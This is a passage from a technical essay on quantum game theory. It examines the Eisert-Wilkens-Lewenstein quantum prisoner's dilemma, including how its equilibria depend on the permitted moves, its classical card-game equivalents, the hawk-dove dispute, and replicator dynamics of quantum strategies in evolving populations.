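Benjamin and Hayden's argument covers all deterministic moves at full entanglement, not just these four. When two qubits are maximally entangled, anything Alice does to hers has the same effect on the pair as some operation Bob could have applied to his. If Alice plays any move X, and Y is the matching operation on Bob's side, Bob can undo Y and then defect. The referee reads C for Alice and D for Bob, so Bob gets 5, as he would in the ordinary game by defecting while she cooperated.

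Bob would need to know X to do this, and in a real game he would not know it. But a pair of moves is a Nash equilibrium only if neither player would want to change after learning the other's move. Bob always has a reply that gives him 5, so he would want to change unless he was already getting 5, and the same is true of Alice. No result gives both players 5, so no pair of definite moves is an equilibrium.

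The argument depends little on the payoffs, provided that the two players do not prefer the same outcome. Benjamin and Hayden noted that it extends to larger games. Bolonek-Lasoń (2014), in *Quantum two-players games, Entanglement and Nash equilibria*, proved it for two players with any number of ordinary options, except for trivial equilibria. The proof relies on the geometry of the players' operations and does not use an explicit gate or payoff table.

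### Equilibria for players who randomise

Players can protect themselves from a perfect reply by choosing their moves at random. In Benjamin and Hayden's equilibrium, each player draws an operation uniformly from the whole set. All four results are then equally likely whatever the opponent does, so each player expects the average of T, R, P and S, which is 2.25 with the standard payoffs. Neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, because every move has the same expected payoff against an opponent who chooses this way.

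A player does not need infinitely many operations to do this. Landsburg (2006), in *Nash Equilibria in Quantum Games*, proved that at full entanglement any random strategy is equivalent to a random choice among at most four operations. The uniform choice is equivalent to playing C, D, Q and E with probability 1/4 each. One can check this by adding up any row or column of the last table, which always gives 9.

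Eisert and colleagues had also reached 2.25 in their 1999 paper. In a note at the end, they considered players who may do anything to their qubits that quantum mechanics allows, including scrambling them completely. They found that the unique equilibrium of the main text gives way to a continuous set of equilibria and an isolated one, in which both players scramble their qubits and expect 2.25. They thought players would settle on the isolated one because it stands out from the rest. Their main result of 3 each therefore depended on the smaller set of moves, as they conceded in the note, though they had called that set sufficient in the text.

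Whether 2.25 counts as an escape from the dilemma depends on the payoffs. Benjamin and Hayden gave two further examples:

| T, R, P, S | Mutual defection | Random equilibrium | Mutual cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 1 | 2.25 | 3 |
| 6, 5, 4, 0 | 4 | 3.75 | 5 |
| 9, 3, 1, 0 | 1 | 3.25 | 3 |

In the 6, 5, 4, 0 game the quantum players end up worse off than ordinary defectors. In the 9, 3, 1, 0 game they do better than ordinary cooperators, but only because that game breaks the common requirement that R exceed the average of T and S. Two ordinary players who took turns exploiting each other would average 4.5. When R exceeds that average, the random equilibrium always gives a lower payoff than mutual cooperation, because T + S is below 2R and P is below R. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1 it gives 1, half the payoff from mutual cooperation.

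Landsburg describes another equilibrium of the standard game, which he credits to Eisert and Wilkens, in which each player's average payoff is 2.5. In terms of the four moves, one player chooses between C and Q by tossing a coin, and the other chooses between D and E in the same way. Every pairing gives one player 5 and the other 0. The players do better than they would by choosing uniformly at random because they avoid mutual defection, but they never reach mutual cooperation.

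### Partial entanglement

When entanglement is less than full, Bob can no longer undo everything Alice does, and a deterministic equilibrium can exist. *Infinitely Repeated Quantum Games and Strategic Efficiency* (2020) finds one for the full set of operations, in which one player uses D and the other uses E. Without entanglement, both players' measured moves would be D. Entanglement changes both to C with probability sin²γ, so each player's expected payoff is P cos²γ + R sin²γ, or 1 + 2 sin²γ for the standard payoffs. The equilibrium disappears once sin²γ exceeds P/(T − R + P), which is 1/3 for the standard payoffs, because Q then becomes a better reply to D than E is. Each player's expected payoff in this equilibrium is therefore at most 5/3.

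That equilibrium requires the players to agree on who uses D and who uses E. If both follow the same rule instead, the four-move table has an equilibrium in which each plays D or E with equal probability, as long as sin²γ is no more than 2/3. Each then earns 1 + sin²γ on average. Above 2/3 the players also use C and Q, and at full entanglement all four moves are equally likely. The table below compares these equilibria with those for the two-angle set.

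| sin²γ | Equilibrium payoffs in the two-angle set | What each player does when E is allowed | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 each | D or E, 50% each | 1 |
| 0.3 | 3.5 and 1.5 | D or E, 50% each | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 3 each | D or E, 50% each | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 3 each | D or E, 40% each; C or Q, 10% each | 2.04 |
| 1 | 3 each | all four moves, 25% each | 2.25 |

Entanglement still helps when E is available, but only gradually, and it never makes the players cooperate fully. In these equilibria, each player reads C at most half the time.

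The choice of moves therefore also affects any estimate of γ from behaviour. Suppose that 25% of the readings are C. If E is allowed and both players toss a coin between D and E, the cooperation rate is half of sin²γ, so sin²γ must be 0.5 and γ ≈ 0.785. If the players have only the two-angle set and use the mixed equilibrium of D and Q that Elgazzar selected, the cooperation rate is 5 sin²γ − 1, so sin²γ = 0.25 and γ ≈ 0.524. A modeller cannot tell from these data alone which γ to report.

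In *Quantum Game Theory Based on the Schmidt Decomposition*, Ichikawa, Tsutsui and Cheon used a different formulation, which makes explicit how entangled the players' joint strategy is, and solved it for every degree of entanglement. They found that entanglement can turn the prisoner's dilemma into a different dilemma but does not resolve it.

### The miracle move

Eisert and colleagues claim that the miracle move, M = U(π/2, π/2), guarantees Alice a payoff of at least 3 at full entanglement. This guarantee also depends on the moves allowed, because it assumes that Bob has only the ordinary moves U(θ, 0).

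Bordg and He (2019), in a paper also titled *Comment on "Quantum Games and Quantum Strategies"*, recalculated these payoffs. They found that M earns Alice 3 − 2 sin θ and Bob (1 + sin θ)/2 against U(θ, 0). If Bob plays U(π/2, 0), halfway between C and D, both get 1. They attributed the original claim to a sign error, 3 + 2 sin θ instead of 3 − 2 sin θ. In their view, the two-angle game has no miracle move, and the further claim that always playing M would beat tit-for-tat is unsupported.

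Their arithmetic is right for the gate used in the calculations above and in the preprint of the 1999 paper. The published version has a minus sign in the gate's exponent, which makes no difference for C, D and Q but changes the answer here. M is an equal combination of D and Q, and the sign determines whether the two parts reinforce or cancel when Bob's move is a combination of C and D. Repeating the calculation with the minus sign gives 3 + 2 sin θ, as the original authors said. A computer proof would not settle this, because a proof checker takes the definition of the gate as given. *Certified Quantum Computation in Isabelle/HOL* (2020), which formalises the quantum prisoner's dilemma for a proof checker, defines the gate with the plus sign.

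The dispute matters less if Bob simply chooses C or D, or tosses a real coin between them. Alice then gets exactly 3 from M with either sign. She could get the same by tossing a coin between D and Q, which gives her an average of (5 + 1)/2 against C and (1 + 5)/2 against D. Bob's reply U(π/2, 0), unlike a coin toss, is a quantum operation that keeps a definite phase between its C and D parts. Flitney and Abbott (2003) point out in *Advantage of a quantum player over a classical one* that operations of this kind match a classical random choice only when both players use them.

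Flitney and Abbott let the quantum player use the full set of operations. Their player assumes that the opponent has made the average move U(π/2, 0), undoes it, and then steers towards a preferred result. This gives four miracle moves, one for each possible result. Bordg and He examined one of them and found that when Bob plays C or D, it gives Alice only 1.5 and Bob 4. Against U(π/2, 0) it gives both players 3, so it is the move that steers towards mutual cooperation.

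Alice would do better to steer towards her own payoff of 5. With the plus sign in the gate, she can do so by playing (Q − D)/√2, which earns her 3 + 2 sin θ. This restores her guarantee of 3, provided that θ runs from 0 to π. But Bob could just as well turn his qubit the other way, by U(−π/2, 0), which also acts like a fair coin when both players use such moves, and both would then get 1. So Alice has a guarantee of 3 against the whole family only if Bob may turn his qubit in one direction but not the other.

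### Which sets of moves are consistent

The results for a two-angle set depend on where it places its phases. Flitney and Hollenberg (2007), in *Nash equilibria in quantum games with generalized two-parameter strategies*, studied a family of such sets labelled by a number k. In one version, the players have an equilibrium worth 3 each only if sin²γ cos²(kπ/2) is at least 2/5. The threshold for sin²γ is therefore the usual 2/5 at k = 0 and 4/5 at k = 1/2, and beyond about k = 0.56 no amount of entanglement is enough. They described k as arbitrary and found that most of the thresholds and payoffs depend on it. Iqbal and Abbott (2026), in *Evolutionary stability and payoff equivalence in an Eisert–Wilkens–Lewenstein quantum game*, showed for a coordination game that the choice of moves can also determine whether a strategy is evolutionarily stable.

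Frąckiewicz, Gorczyca-Goraj and Szopa (2024), in *Permissible four-strategy quantum extensions of classical games*, proposed a test that any set of moves should pass. The order in which the options are listed makes no difference in an ordinary game, so it should not affect the quantum version either. The full set of operations passes this test, but the two-angle set in common use fails it.

If the referee sets up the same dilemma the other way round, so that an untouched qubit counts as defection and a flipped one as cooperation, the move that changes only the phases acts as E, because it counts as defection when the other player's move is of the same kind. The players can then choose from C, D and E instead of C, D and Q. The four-move table shows that, at full entanglement, the best reply to D is E, the best reply to E is C, and the best reply to C is D. No pair of these moves is an equilibrium,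 so the cooperative solution is lost even though the dilemma has not changed.

Frąckiewicz and colleagues then looked for every pair of quantum moves that passes the test at full entanglement when added to C and D. They found five families, one of which includes the set C, D, Q, E. *Nash equilibria in four-strategy quantum game extensions of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Frąckiewicz, Gorczyca-Goraj and colleagues, 2024) works out all the deterministic equilibria in these families for any prisoner's dilemma payoffs. With payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0, the best equal payoff in these equilibria is 2.5, below the 3 each player gets from mutual cooperation. In some cases mutual defection remains the only equilibrium, and in others there is no deterministic equilibrium.

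One of the sets of moves with an equilibrium payoff of 2.5 replaces Q with a move halfway between C and Q, which multiplies the C amplitude by e^(iπ/4) and the D amplitude by e^(−iπ/4). In equilibrium, one player uses this move and the other uses D, and each gets 5 half the time and 0 otherwise.

This set passes the relabelling test but fails Benjamin and Hayden's, because a player who applies the halfway move twice has applied Q, which is not in the set. The set C, D, Q, E passes both, since applying any two of its moves in succession gives one of the four, apart from a sign that has no effect. With these four moves, the game has no deterministic equilibrium at full entanglement.

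### When a restriction is justified

*Nash Equilibrium in the Quantum Battle of Sexes Game* gives an early defence of small move sets, arguing that there is virtually no equilibrium when all operations are allowed. That is true only of deterministic moves at full entanglement. Equilibria in random moves always exist, and in any case, wanting a definite solution is not evidence about which moves the players can make.

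A better defence would start from the limits of real equipment, since Eisert and colleagues' model includes the instruments with which each player manipulates a qubit. If a referee gives each player a sealed box with buttons for C, D and Q, and each box works only once, then the players cannot use E, and mutual Q is an equilibrium above the threshold. This setup is consistent, but the single use is essential, because with two presses a player could produce E by applying D and then Q.

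The restriction on moves, however, needs a justification other than the cooperation it produces. In a magnetic resonance experiment like that of Du and colleagues, D and E are half-turns of a spin about two perpendicular axes, and an experimenter can switch between them by shifting the phase of a radio pulse. A designer who allowed D but not E would therefore be making a deliberate choice.

Landsburg's argument for the full set applies where the referee does not control the equipment. He compares quantum moves with coin tosses. A referee who receives the message "I cooperate" cannot tell whether the player decided or tossed a coin, so game theorists include random choices in the model. Similarly, if players send their moves as qubits prepared on their own machines, the referee cannot detect which operations they used and so cannot forbid any of them.

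People and other organisms that play social dilemmas have neither a sealed box nor a quantum computer. A modeller who gives them C, D and Q has to explain what a Q player actually does and why nobody in the population can do what an E player does. Without that explanation, the modeller has no more reason to predict payoffs of 3 each than 2.25.

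## Writing the same game without quantum mechanics

One account of what a Q player does involves no qubits at all. In 2002 the physicists van Enk and Pike, in *Classical Rules in Quantum Games*, wrote down both players' payoffs at full entanglement when the permitted moves are C, D and Q:

| | Other plays C | Other plays D | Other plays Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 1, 1 |
| D | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 5 |
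| Q | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 3, 3 |

People could play this game from a printed sheet without knowing any quantum mechanics. A player who picks Q counts as a defector and reverses the other player's choice, but if both players pick Q, both count as cooperators.

Van Enk and Pike concluded that the quantum solution is not quantum mechanical, because mutual Q is an equilibrium of an ordinary game with three options. They also concluded that it does not solve the prisoner's dilemma, which is a different game with only two options. They contrasted it with Shor's algorithm, a quantum method for factoring large numbers, which solves a problem that people already had and for which they knew of no efficient classical method. They also thought it went against the spirit of the story for an interrogator to help the prisoners by giving them an entangled state.

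### Labels and reversals

The same translation works for the four-move table at any γ. Give each player a card with two things to fill in: a label, white or black, and a move, cooperate or defect. The referee collects both cards and follows two rules:

- If the labels match, pay out from the ordinary table.
- If the labels differ, reverse both moves with probability sin²γ, then pay out from the ordinary table.

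White with cooperate corresponds to C, white with defect to D, black with cooperate to Q, and black with defect to E. If sin²γ is 0.3 and a white defector meets a black cooperator, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0 in 70% of games. In the other 30%, the referee reverses both moves, so the payoffs swap. The averages are 3.5 and 1.5, the same as D and Q earn against each other in the quantum game. The other entries match in the same way. In the card game, sin²γ is how often the referee reverses the moves of two players whose labels differ.

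If all four cards are legal, the labels do not remove the dilemma, because two black players face the ordinary game and each gains by defecting. The restricted set of moves makes the black defect card illegal, so choosing black amounts to a binding promise to cooperate. The referee protects black players by reversing some of the games in which a white defector tries to exploit them. Above the threshold for mutual Q, sin²γ = 2/5, reversals are so frequent that a white defector would do better by choosing black.

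Black cooperators need both the ban and the reversals for protection. The reversals keep white defectors from exploiting them freely, and the ban keeps black defectors from doing so. The protection is clumsy because the reversals also hurt a white cooperator who meets a black cooperator.

A modeller who uses the restricted set therefore assumes that the population has some kind of referee, which can hold individuals to a promise and acts with probability sin²γ against those who have not promised. Courts do something loosely similar among people. But evidence for such a referee would be evidence about an institution and would have no bearing on entanglement.

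### Building the table before running a simulation

A simulation of an evolving population typically uses a quantum game only through its payoffs. Once the modeller has filled in the table, the program gives the same results whether the numbers came from qubits or from cards. It is therefore worth writing out the classical version first and asking whether the referee's rules describe anything in the population. The work takes four steps:

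1. List every available move, including any that a player could make by using two listed moves in succession.
2. For each pair of moves, calculate the probabilities of CC, CD, DC and DD as formulas in γ, with the same starting state and the same final gate throughout.
3. Combine the probabilities with T, R, P and S to get the payoffs, and look for a referee's rule that would produce them.
4. Find any moves with identical payoffs and decide whether to count them as one strategy.

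Merging moves with identical payoffs does not change the Nash equilibria, but it can determine whether a strategy is an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS). At γ = 0, D and E earn the same against every move. Defection is an ESS if D and E count as one strategy, but if they count as two, neither is an ESS, because a mutant playing one earns as much as a population playing the other. Iqbal and Abbott found a similar effect with entanglement in a coordination game where players may use any one-qubit operation. Each operation has infinitely many others with the same payoffs, so none of them is an ESS. After merging these duplicates, the strategy they studied became an ESS for every γ above zero. They regard merging as a modelling choice, since the merged operations are physically different, and they ask authors who claim that entanglement stabilises a strategy to state whether they merged duplicates.

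The card game is one case of a general result. According to *The Role of Correlation in Quantum and Classical Games* (2012), a classical model can always reproduce a two-player quantum game in which each player has a finite list of moves and the referee measures both objects together. The model may be a noisy communication channel, with correlated noise if the quantum game uses entanglement. In the card game, the cards are the messages, and the referee's reversals are noise that corrupts both messages or neither. The paper also found that simple quantum versions can turn the prisoner's dilemma into chicken, and that the classical part of the correlation accounts for the whole change.

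*Permissible extensions of classical to quantum games combining three strategies* (2024) describes the tables that result from adding one quantum move as "basically classical", but says that players still need tools for handling entangled states. Players do need them to play the quantum version in a laboratory, but a modeller who needs only the payoffs can do without them.

### Moves between C and D

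A finite table can mislead when players have a continuous range of moves, because U(θ, 0) matches a coin toss between C and D only if both players use moves of this form. Frąckiewicz (2020), in *Nonclassical rules in quantum games*, showed how this can remove an equilibrium. He added to C and D a single quantum move, N, which is halfway between C and E.

At full entanglement, the table for C, D and N has an equilibrium where one player uses D and gets 4 and the other uses N and gets 1.5. If the first player may also use U(π/2, 0), the move halfway between C and D, she can get 5 against N, so this is no longer an equilibrium. Tossing a coin between C and D would give her only 4, because both moves earn 4 against N. The halfway move does better because the amplitudes of its C and D parts combine before the measurement, whereas a coin toss combines only probabilities.

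Frąckiewicz is right that a table with three options is not the whole EWL game, but the whole game can still have a classical description. *Quantum Game Theory* (Landsburg, 2011) gives one for full entanglement. Each player submits four numbers whose squares add up to 1. The referee combines the two lists using the rule for multiplying quaternions, which extend the complex numbers, and gets a third list of four numbers. The squares of these numbers are the probabilities of the four results, so the referee can calculate them and draw a result with an ordinary random device.

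Frąckiewicz also rejects the charge that the scheme changes the rules. Game theorists let players randomise without calling it a new game, and he sees quantum moves as a further extension of the same kind. Under both, each play ends in one of the four ordinary results.

However, randomising between C and D is never a better reply to a defector than D, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium. At full entanglement Q is a better reply, so that equilibrium disappears. Players can also toss coins on their own, whereas Q has no effect unless a referee entangles the qubits before the moves and disentangles them afterwards. In his thesis, *Entanglement in quantum information theory*, Eisert accepts that the rules determine the nature of a game and finds it unsurprising that the payoffs depend on the permitted moves.

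### Shared entanglement without a referee

Landsburg distinguishes two uses of quantum technology in games. In quantum randomisation, players privately measure entangled particles and use the results to choose their moves. In quantum communication, they send their moves to a referee using quantum objects, as in the EWL scheme.

Quantum randomisation cannot help anyone in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that Alice and Bob share a pair of entangled qubits and agree to cooperate if they read C and defect if they read D. If their readings always match, Alice knows when she reads C that Bob will cooperate, so she can get 5 by defecting rather than 3 by cooperating. If the match is imperfect, let q be the probability that Bob cooperates, given what Alice has read. Defecting gains her 2 if he cooperates and 1 if he defects, an average of 1 + q. This is positive for every q, so she always defects.

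The argument needs only the assumption that Alice's decision leaves Bob's unchanged, however the correlation arises. Shared particles satisfy this assumption because nothing Alice does to her particle alters the probabilities of the measurement outcomes for Bob's.

Robert Aumann introduced the concept of correlated equilibrium, in which a shared random source gives each player private advice and no player gains by disobeying it. Dahl and Landsburg (2011) explain in *Quantum Strategies* that in games without private information, every equilibrium that players can reach by quantum randomisation is also a correlated equilibrium. A strictly dominated move, one that always earns less than some other move, cannot be part of a correlated equilibrium, because a player advised to make it would gain by disobeying. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is strictly dominated, so the game's only correlated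 equilibrium is mutual defection.

Correlation can help in games with no dominant move. In one of Landsburg's examples, the players get nothing if they choose the same option, and if they choose differently, one gets 2 and the other gets 1. With maximally entangled particles, they can always choose differently and have equal chances of getting the 2, so each gets 1.5 on average. They could get the same average by using a coin that both can see.

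Some correlated equilibria also fail when players can choose their sources of advice. Suppose that, in the same game, one player's advice differs from the other's three times out of four. Following it is an equilibrium if she has no other source. But if she could consult a source whose advice differs from the other player's five times out of six, she would switch to it.

This argument does not apply to the EWL scheme, because Alice's move changes Bob's result. If Bob plays D at full entanglement, the referee reads D for him when Alice plays C, and C when she plays Q. This is possible because the referee has both qubits when he applies the inverse gate. Van Enk and Pike likewise observed that non-local correlations play no role in these games, since the qubits travel to one place for the final measurement.

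Marinatto and Weber's scheme has no inverse gate but still alters the dilemma at high values of γ, because the referee reads the qubits and treats the readings as the players' moves. If the players read their own qubits and could then choose their moves freely, they would both defect.

A modeller could reply that real games have referees too. Landsburg notes that payoffs depend on both players' choices, so information about both must come together somewhere. For firms that set prices, this happens in the market. On that reading, γ describes the process that settles the payoffs rather than a bond between the players. The modeller would then have to identify a process that sometimes gives a defector a cooperator's payoff, and explain why this happens only when the players' labels differ.

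### Communication costs and Bell-type inequalities

Eisert and his co-authors expected the objection that people could play their game by classical means. They wrote that Alice and Bob could telephone their choices of angles to a judge, who would calculate the probabilities of the four results and toss a biased four-sided coin. They replied that this requires the players to send four real numbers, whereas the quantum version needs much less communication. They concluded that where communication is limited, only quantum mechanics allows players to play the game.

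The quantum version saves much less communication than the comparison suggests. A player with four options needs two bits to name one, a bit for the label and a bit for the move. In the quantum version each player returns one qubit, but the referee has to send it first, so the total traffic is the same. Players with a continuous range of moves do not need to send exact real numbers, because ten binary digits for each angle fix the payoffs to within about 0.02.

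Lee and Johnson (2002), in *Quantum Game Theory*, show that quantum games can be more efficient than classical ones, and they derive an upper limit on this efficiency that some games reach. Efficiency matters when communication is limited, but the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma don't depend on how much communication the players use to send their moves. The lecture notes *Quantum Games*, by Eisert and Wilkens, observe that game theory does not explicitly deal with how a player's decision is transmitted. Van Enk and Pike accept that the classical model of the full game is inefficient, but argue that efficiency plays no role in the dilemma. *Investigations in quantum games using EPR-type set-ups* explains that this is because the players meet only once.

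Eisert and colleagues also argued that no local hidden-variable model can reproduce the probabilities in the EWL game. In such a model, each particle carries instructions for its own result, which does not depend on what anyone does to the other particle. These models imply inequalities between the probabilities of the four results, and the game's probabilities violate them.

This is true, but the telephone version of the game violates the same inequalities, because the judge reproduces the same probabilities. He can do so because he knows both players' choices, which a local model does not allow. The card game also breaks the local assumption, since Bob's result depends on Alice's label. A violation is evidence of something quantum only if neither player's choice can influence the other's result.

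### The dispute over hawk–dove

In *Negating van Enk-Pike's assertion on quantum games*, Vyas and Benjamin (2017) claimed to have found a quantum equilibrium that players of the classical game could not reach. Their main example was hawk–dove, in which two animals compete for a resource. Hawks fight and doves only display, retreating if attacked. They made the same claim for the prisoner's dilemma, where a random strategy on an entangled state gave each player a payoff of 2.5.

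Groisman (2018), in *When quantum games can be played classically*, found that their table for the dilemma combined two different games. The entries for C, D and Q came from the EWL scheme. The entries of 2.5 came from a different entangled state, with no disentangling step. If the same state and procedure apply throughout, two players who both use C or both use D get 2 each, and a player using C against one using D gets 2.5, as does the other. (Groisman also gives 2.5 for C against Q, but it should be 2, since Q changes only phases and the referee measures directly.)

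Marinatto and Weber's scheme gives those same payoffs for C and D at γ = π/2, where a fair coin could replace the qubits. Players in the ordinary dilemma can also earn 2.5 each if both cooperate independently with a probability of about 0.63, though each would earn more by defecting.

A revised version, *Is the essence of a quantum game captured completely...*, by Jabir T, Vyas and Benjamin, appeared in 2021. In its hawk–dove game, two hawks get −25 each, two doves get 15 each, and a hawk that meets a dove gets 50 while the dove gets nothing. The players share a maximally entangled pair and may use only Q and the miracle move, M. If each player tosses a coin to choose between Q and M, each expects a payoff of 16.25. Jabir T and colleagues note that this exceeds the 15 two doves get, and say that a purely classical game cannot replicate it.

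Players can get the same result without quantum mechanics. When both players toss a coin to choose between Q and M, the outcome is two doves with probability 9/16, a hawk and a dove with probability 3/16 each way round, and two hawks with probability 1/16. Two ordinary players who independently play dove three-quarters of the time produce the same probabilities, so they also earn 16.25 each. The two methods would give equal earnings under any other payoffs too. In the version of the prisoner's dilemma in the paper's appendix, the random strategy gives 2.69 each, which is what two people earn if each independently cooperates three-quarters of the time.

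The random strategy is not an equilibrium either, because in their table a player who faces it can get 23.75 by always choosing Q. The equilibrium is mutual Q, which gives each player 15. It too depends on the restriction to two moves, since a player who could use hawk's counterpart of E would get 50 against Q. They also calculate a classical correlated equilibrium, in which a coin decides who plays hawk and who plays dove, that gives each player 25.

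The dispute also rests on a misreading. Jabir T and colleagues say van Enk and Pike claimed that the original game already contains the quantum solution. Van Enk and Pike had said that a classical game with an enlarged payoff table contains it, and had stressed that this was a new game. The 2021 version accepts Groisman's point that solving the quantum game does not solve the original one, which was half of van Enk and Pike's argument.

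### Games in which entanglement does help

Van Enk and Pike suggested that physicists instead study games that exploit non-classical correlations. In these games, the players stay apart, each has private information, and no referee recombines their particles.

In a simple example from Dahl and Landsburg, two players who cannot communicate are each asked either whether they like cats or whether they like dogs, with a separate coin toss choosing each question. They win if their answers agree, unless both are asked about cats, when they win if their answers differ. Without quantum resources, they can win at most 75% of the time, which they achieve by always agreeing. By measuring entangled particles at angles that depend on the questions, they can win about 85% of the time.

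No classical plan can match this. The four possible answers can be arranged in a chain: Alice on cats, Bob on dogs, Alice on dogs, Bob on cats. With the quantum strategy, each of the three pairs of neighbours disagrees 15% of the time. If all four answers existed in advance, the two ends could disagree at most 45% of the time, because whenever the ends disagree, at least one pair of neighbours must too. But the ends are the two answers about cats, and the quantum strategy makes them disagree 85% of the time. Laboratory experiments confirm that particles behave this way. Neither player learns anything about the other's question, so the advantage involves no hidden message.

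*Quantum Advantage in Bayesian Games* (Milchtaich, 2025) describes the magic square game, which players can always win if they share two entangled pairs. Alice fills a randomly chosen row of a three-by-three grid with +1s and −1s, and Bob fills a randomly chosen column. The product of Alice's numbers must be +1 and the product of Bob's must be −1. They win if they put the same number in the cell where the row and column cross. No classical plan wins in more than eight of the nine combinations of row and column.

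Milchtaich points out that such examples are hardly games in the economist's sense, because the players want the same thing and have no reason to depart from the plan. When their interests differ, quantum signals can help in another way. If a player could see the advice intended for every piece of private information she might have held, she could work out too much about what the others will do, and might then disobey. With a quantum signal, the measurements she would make for different pieces of private information can be incompatible, so that reading one piece of advice destroys the rest. La Mura, in *Correlated Equilibria of Classical Strategic Games with Quantum Signals*, also found that quantum signals can make players better off than any classical correlated equilibrium does. Under the result that Dahl and Landsburg explain, such gains are possible only in games with private information.

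Adding private information to a social dilemma would not be enough to make entanglement useful. If defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever either player knows and whatever the other does, a player with an entangled particle still does better by defecting. Entanglement could matter only if a player's best move depended on the other's move, which it does not in the prisoner's dilemma.

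## Letting the game evolve in a well-mixed population

An evolutionary model of the quantum game replaces Alice and Bob with a large population. Iqbal and Cheon (2007), in *Evolutionary stability in quantum games*, keep the usual setting of an infinite, well-mixed population in which each individual plays only the strategy it carries. In the EWL version, each individual inherits an operation on a qubit as its strategy, and every pair that meets plays one round of the quantum game. All pairs share the same γ, which is a feature of the environment, like the chance of meeting the same partner again. Selection therefore acts on the moves and does not change γ.

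It is unclear whether anything in nature fits this description. In *Impact of entanglement on the game-theoretical concept of evolutionary stability*, Iqbal suggested molecular interactions as a promising candidate for where quantum strategies might exist under evolutionary pressure. He did not name any such molecules or explain what would do the referee's job of disentangling and measuring the qubits.

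### Q against defectors

In the donation game, the payoffs to the row player for C, D and Q are:

| | Other plays C | Other plays D | Other plays Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | b − c | −c | (b − c) cos²γ |
| D | b | 0 | b cos²γ − c sin²γ |
| Q | (b − c) cos²γ | b sin²γ − c cos²γ | b − c |

Suppose first that the population contains only D and Q, and let q be the share of Q players. Against a D player, Q earns b sin²γ − c cos²γ and D earns 0. Against a Q player, Q earns b − c and D earns b cos²γ − c sin²γ, and the difference is again b sin²γ − c cos²γ. Q's lead is therefore the same whatever the mixture, and the replicator equation becomes

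dq/dt = q(1 − q)(b sin²γ − c cos²γ)

The last factor is positive when b/c > cot²γ. A rare Q player can then invade a population of defectors, and a population of Q players can resist rare defectors. When b/c < cot²γ, rare defectors can invade a population of Q players, but a rare Q player cannot invade a population of defectors.

Let b = 3, c = 1 and sin²γ = 1/2, so that cot²γ = 1. When Q meets D, half the games end with the Q player paying 1 to give the defector 3, and the other half end with the roles reversed, so each player averages (3 − 1)/2 = 1. Two defectors get nothing and two Q players get 2 each, so Q earns 1 more than D against either opponent. Starting from 1% of the population, Q reaches half at time 4.6 and 99% at time 9.2, exactly as fast as defectors displace ordinary cooperators in the same game.

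Q spreads much more slowly close to the threshold. At sin²γ = 0.26, just above the critical value of 1/4, its lead is only 0.04 and it does not reach half the population until time 115.

Ordinary cooperators complicate the picture, because Q does badly against them. At sin²γ = 1/2 a Q player gets 1 from meeting a cooperator, who would have earned 2 from another cooperator. Q therefore cannot invade a population of C players until defectors have done so. Starting from 98% C, 1% D and 1% Q, the replicator equation gives this course:

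| Time | C | D | Q | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.96 |
| 4 | 64% | 36% | 0.04% | 1.29 |
| 8 | 3% | 96% | 0.3% | 0.07 |
| 12 | 0.06% | 86% | 14% | 0.29 |
| 16 | 0% | 10% | 90% | 1.80 |
| 20 | 0% | 0.2% | 99.8% | 2.00 |

The population ends up about where it began, with nearly everyone getting a payoff of 2, but only after defectors have almost wiped out the cooperators. Meanwhile, Q falls to about 0.04%, which is less than one individual in a population of 1,000, so a real population could easily lose Q by chance before it became useful.

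### Other dilemmas

Outside the donation game, the condition for Q to invade defectors is no longer the condition for it to resist them.

With payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0, Q's payoff advantage over D is 5 sin²γ − 1 − q, where q is the share of the population playing Q, so the advantage shrinks as Q becomes more common. When sin²γ is between 1/5 and 2/5, Q spreads until its share reaches 5 sin²γ − 1. At sin²γ = 0.3, half the population plays Q, half plays D, and the average payoff is 2.25. This is the mixed equilibrium that Elgazzar selected by risk dominance. The replicator equation leads to it without an extra selection principle, because individuals who meet at random cannot arrange for one to play D and the other Q.

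With payoffs 4, 3, 2, 0, Q's payoff advantage over defection is 4 sin²γ − 2 + q, which grows with Q's share of the population, q. At sin²γ = 0.3, Q spreads only if more than 80% of the population already plays it. A population of Q players is therefore stable, but a lone Q mutant among defectors disappears. Showing that entanglement promotes cooperation in such a game also requires explaining how Q could reach that 80% share.

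### Sun's rule and Hamilton's rule

In *The Rule for Evolution of Cooperation in Quantum Games*, Sun (2009) proposed a condition on b/c for cooperation to evolve, printed in the abstract as "b/c > coth2γ". Sun likened its form to that of Nowak's five rules, each of which also requires b/c to exceed a critical value.

The payoff table gives cot²γ, so the "h" in "coth2γ" looks like a misprint and the 2 like an exponent printed on the line. The hyperbolic cotangent, coth, is above 1 for all positive γ. At full entanglement (γ = π/2), Q earns b against a defector, while a defector earns 0 against another defector, so Q spreads however small the benefit. This agrees with cot²(π/2) = 0 but not with coth²(π/2), which is about 1.19. Reading the 2 as a multiplier also fails. At b = 2, c = 1 and γ = π/6, coth 2γ is about 1.28, which would let Q spread, but Q earns −0.25 against defectors.

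Replacing relatedness r with tan²γ in Hamilton's rule gives the correct threshold for Q to out-earn defectors, but not the correct size of its lead. At sin²γ = 1/2, tan²γ is 1, the relatedness of identical twins. With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperators with r = 1 would out-earn defectors by rb − c = 2, but Q's lead is 1. Matching that lead requires r = 2/3, or in general r = sin²γ (b + c)/b. This value depends on b and c, whereas the relatedness of two siblings does not depend on the benefit or cost of helping.

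The benefit also has a different source than in Hamilton's rule, where rb counts help that a cooperator gives to others who may carry the same gene. In the quantum game, b sin²γ is help that a Q player receives from a defector whose move has been reversed. The population is well mixed, so Q players meet each other no more often than by chance, and nothing corresponds to kinship.

Sun calls the rule a prerequisite for cooperation in quantum games. This holds only when the players have the strategies C, D and Q. Sun also gives conditions for resolving chicken and the stag hunt, but Ichikawa and colleagues found that entanglement does not resolve either game or the prisoner's dilemma.

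### The first quantum mutants

Iqbal and Toor's *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies in Quantum Games* is an early study of what happens when a few mutants with quantum moves appear in a population of defectors. It covers three cases, using full entanglement and payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0.

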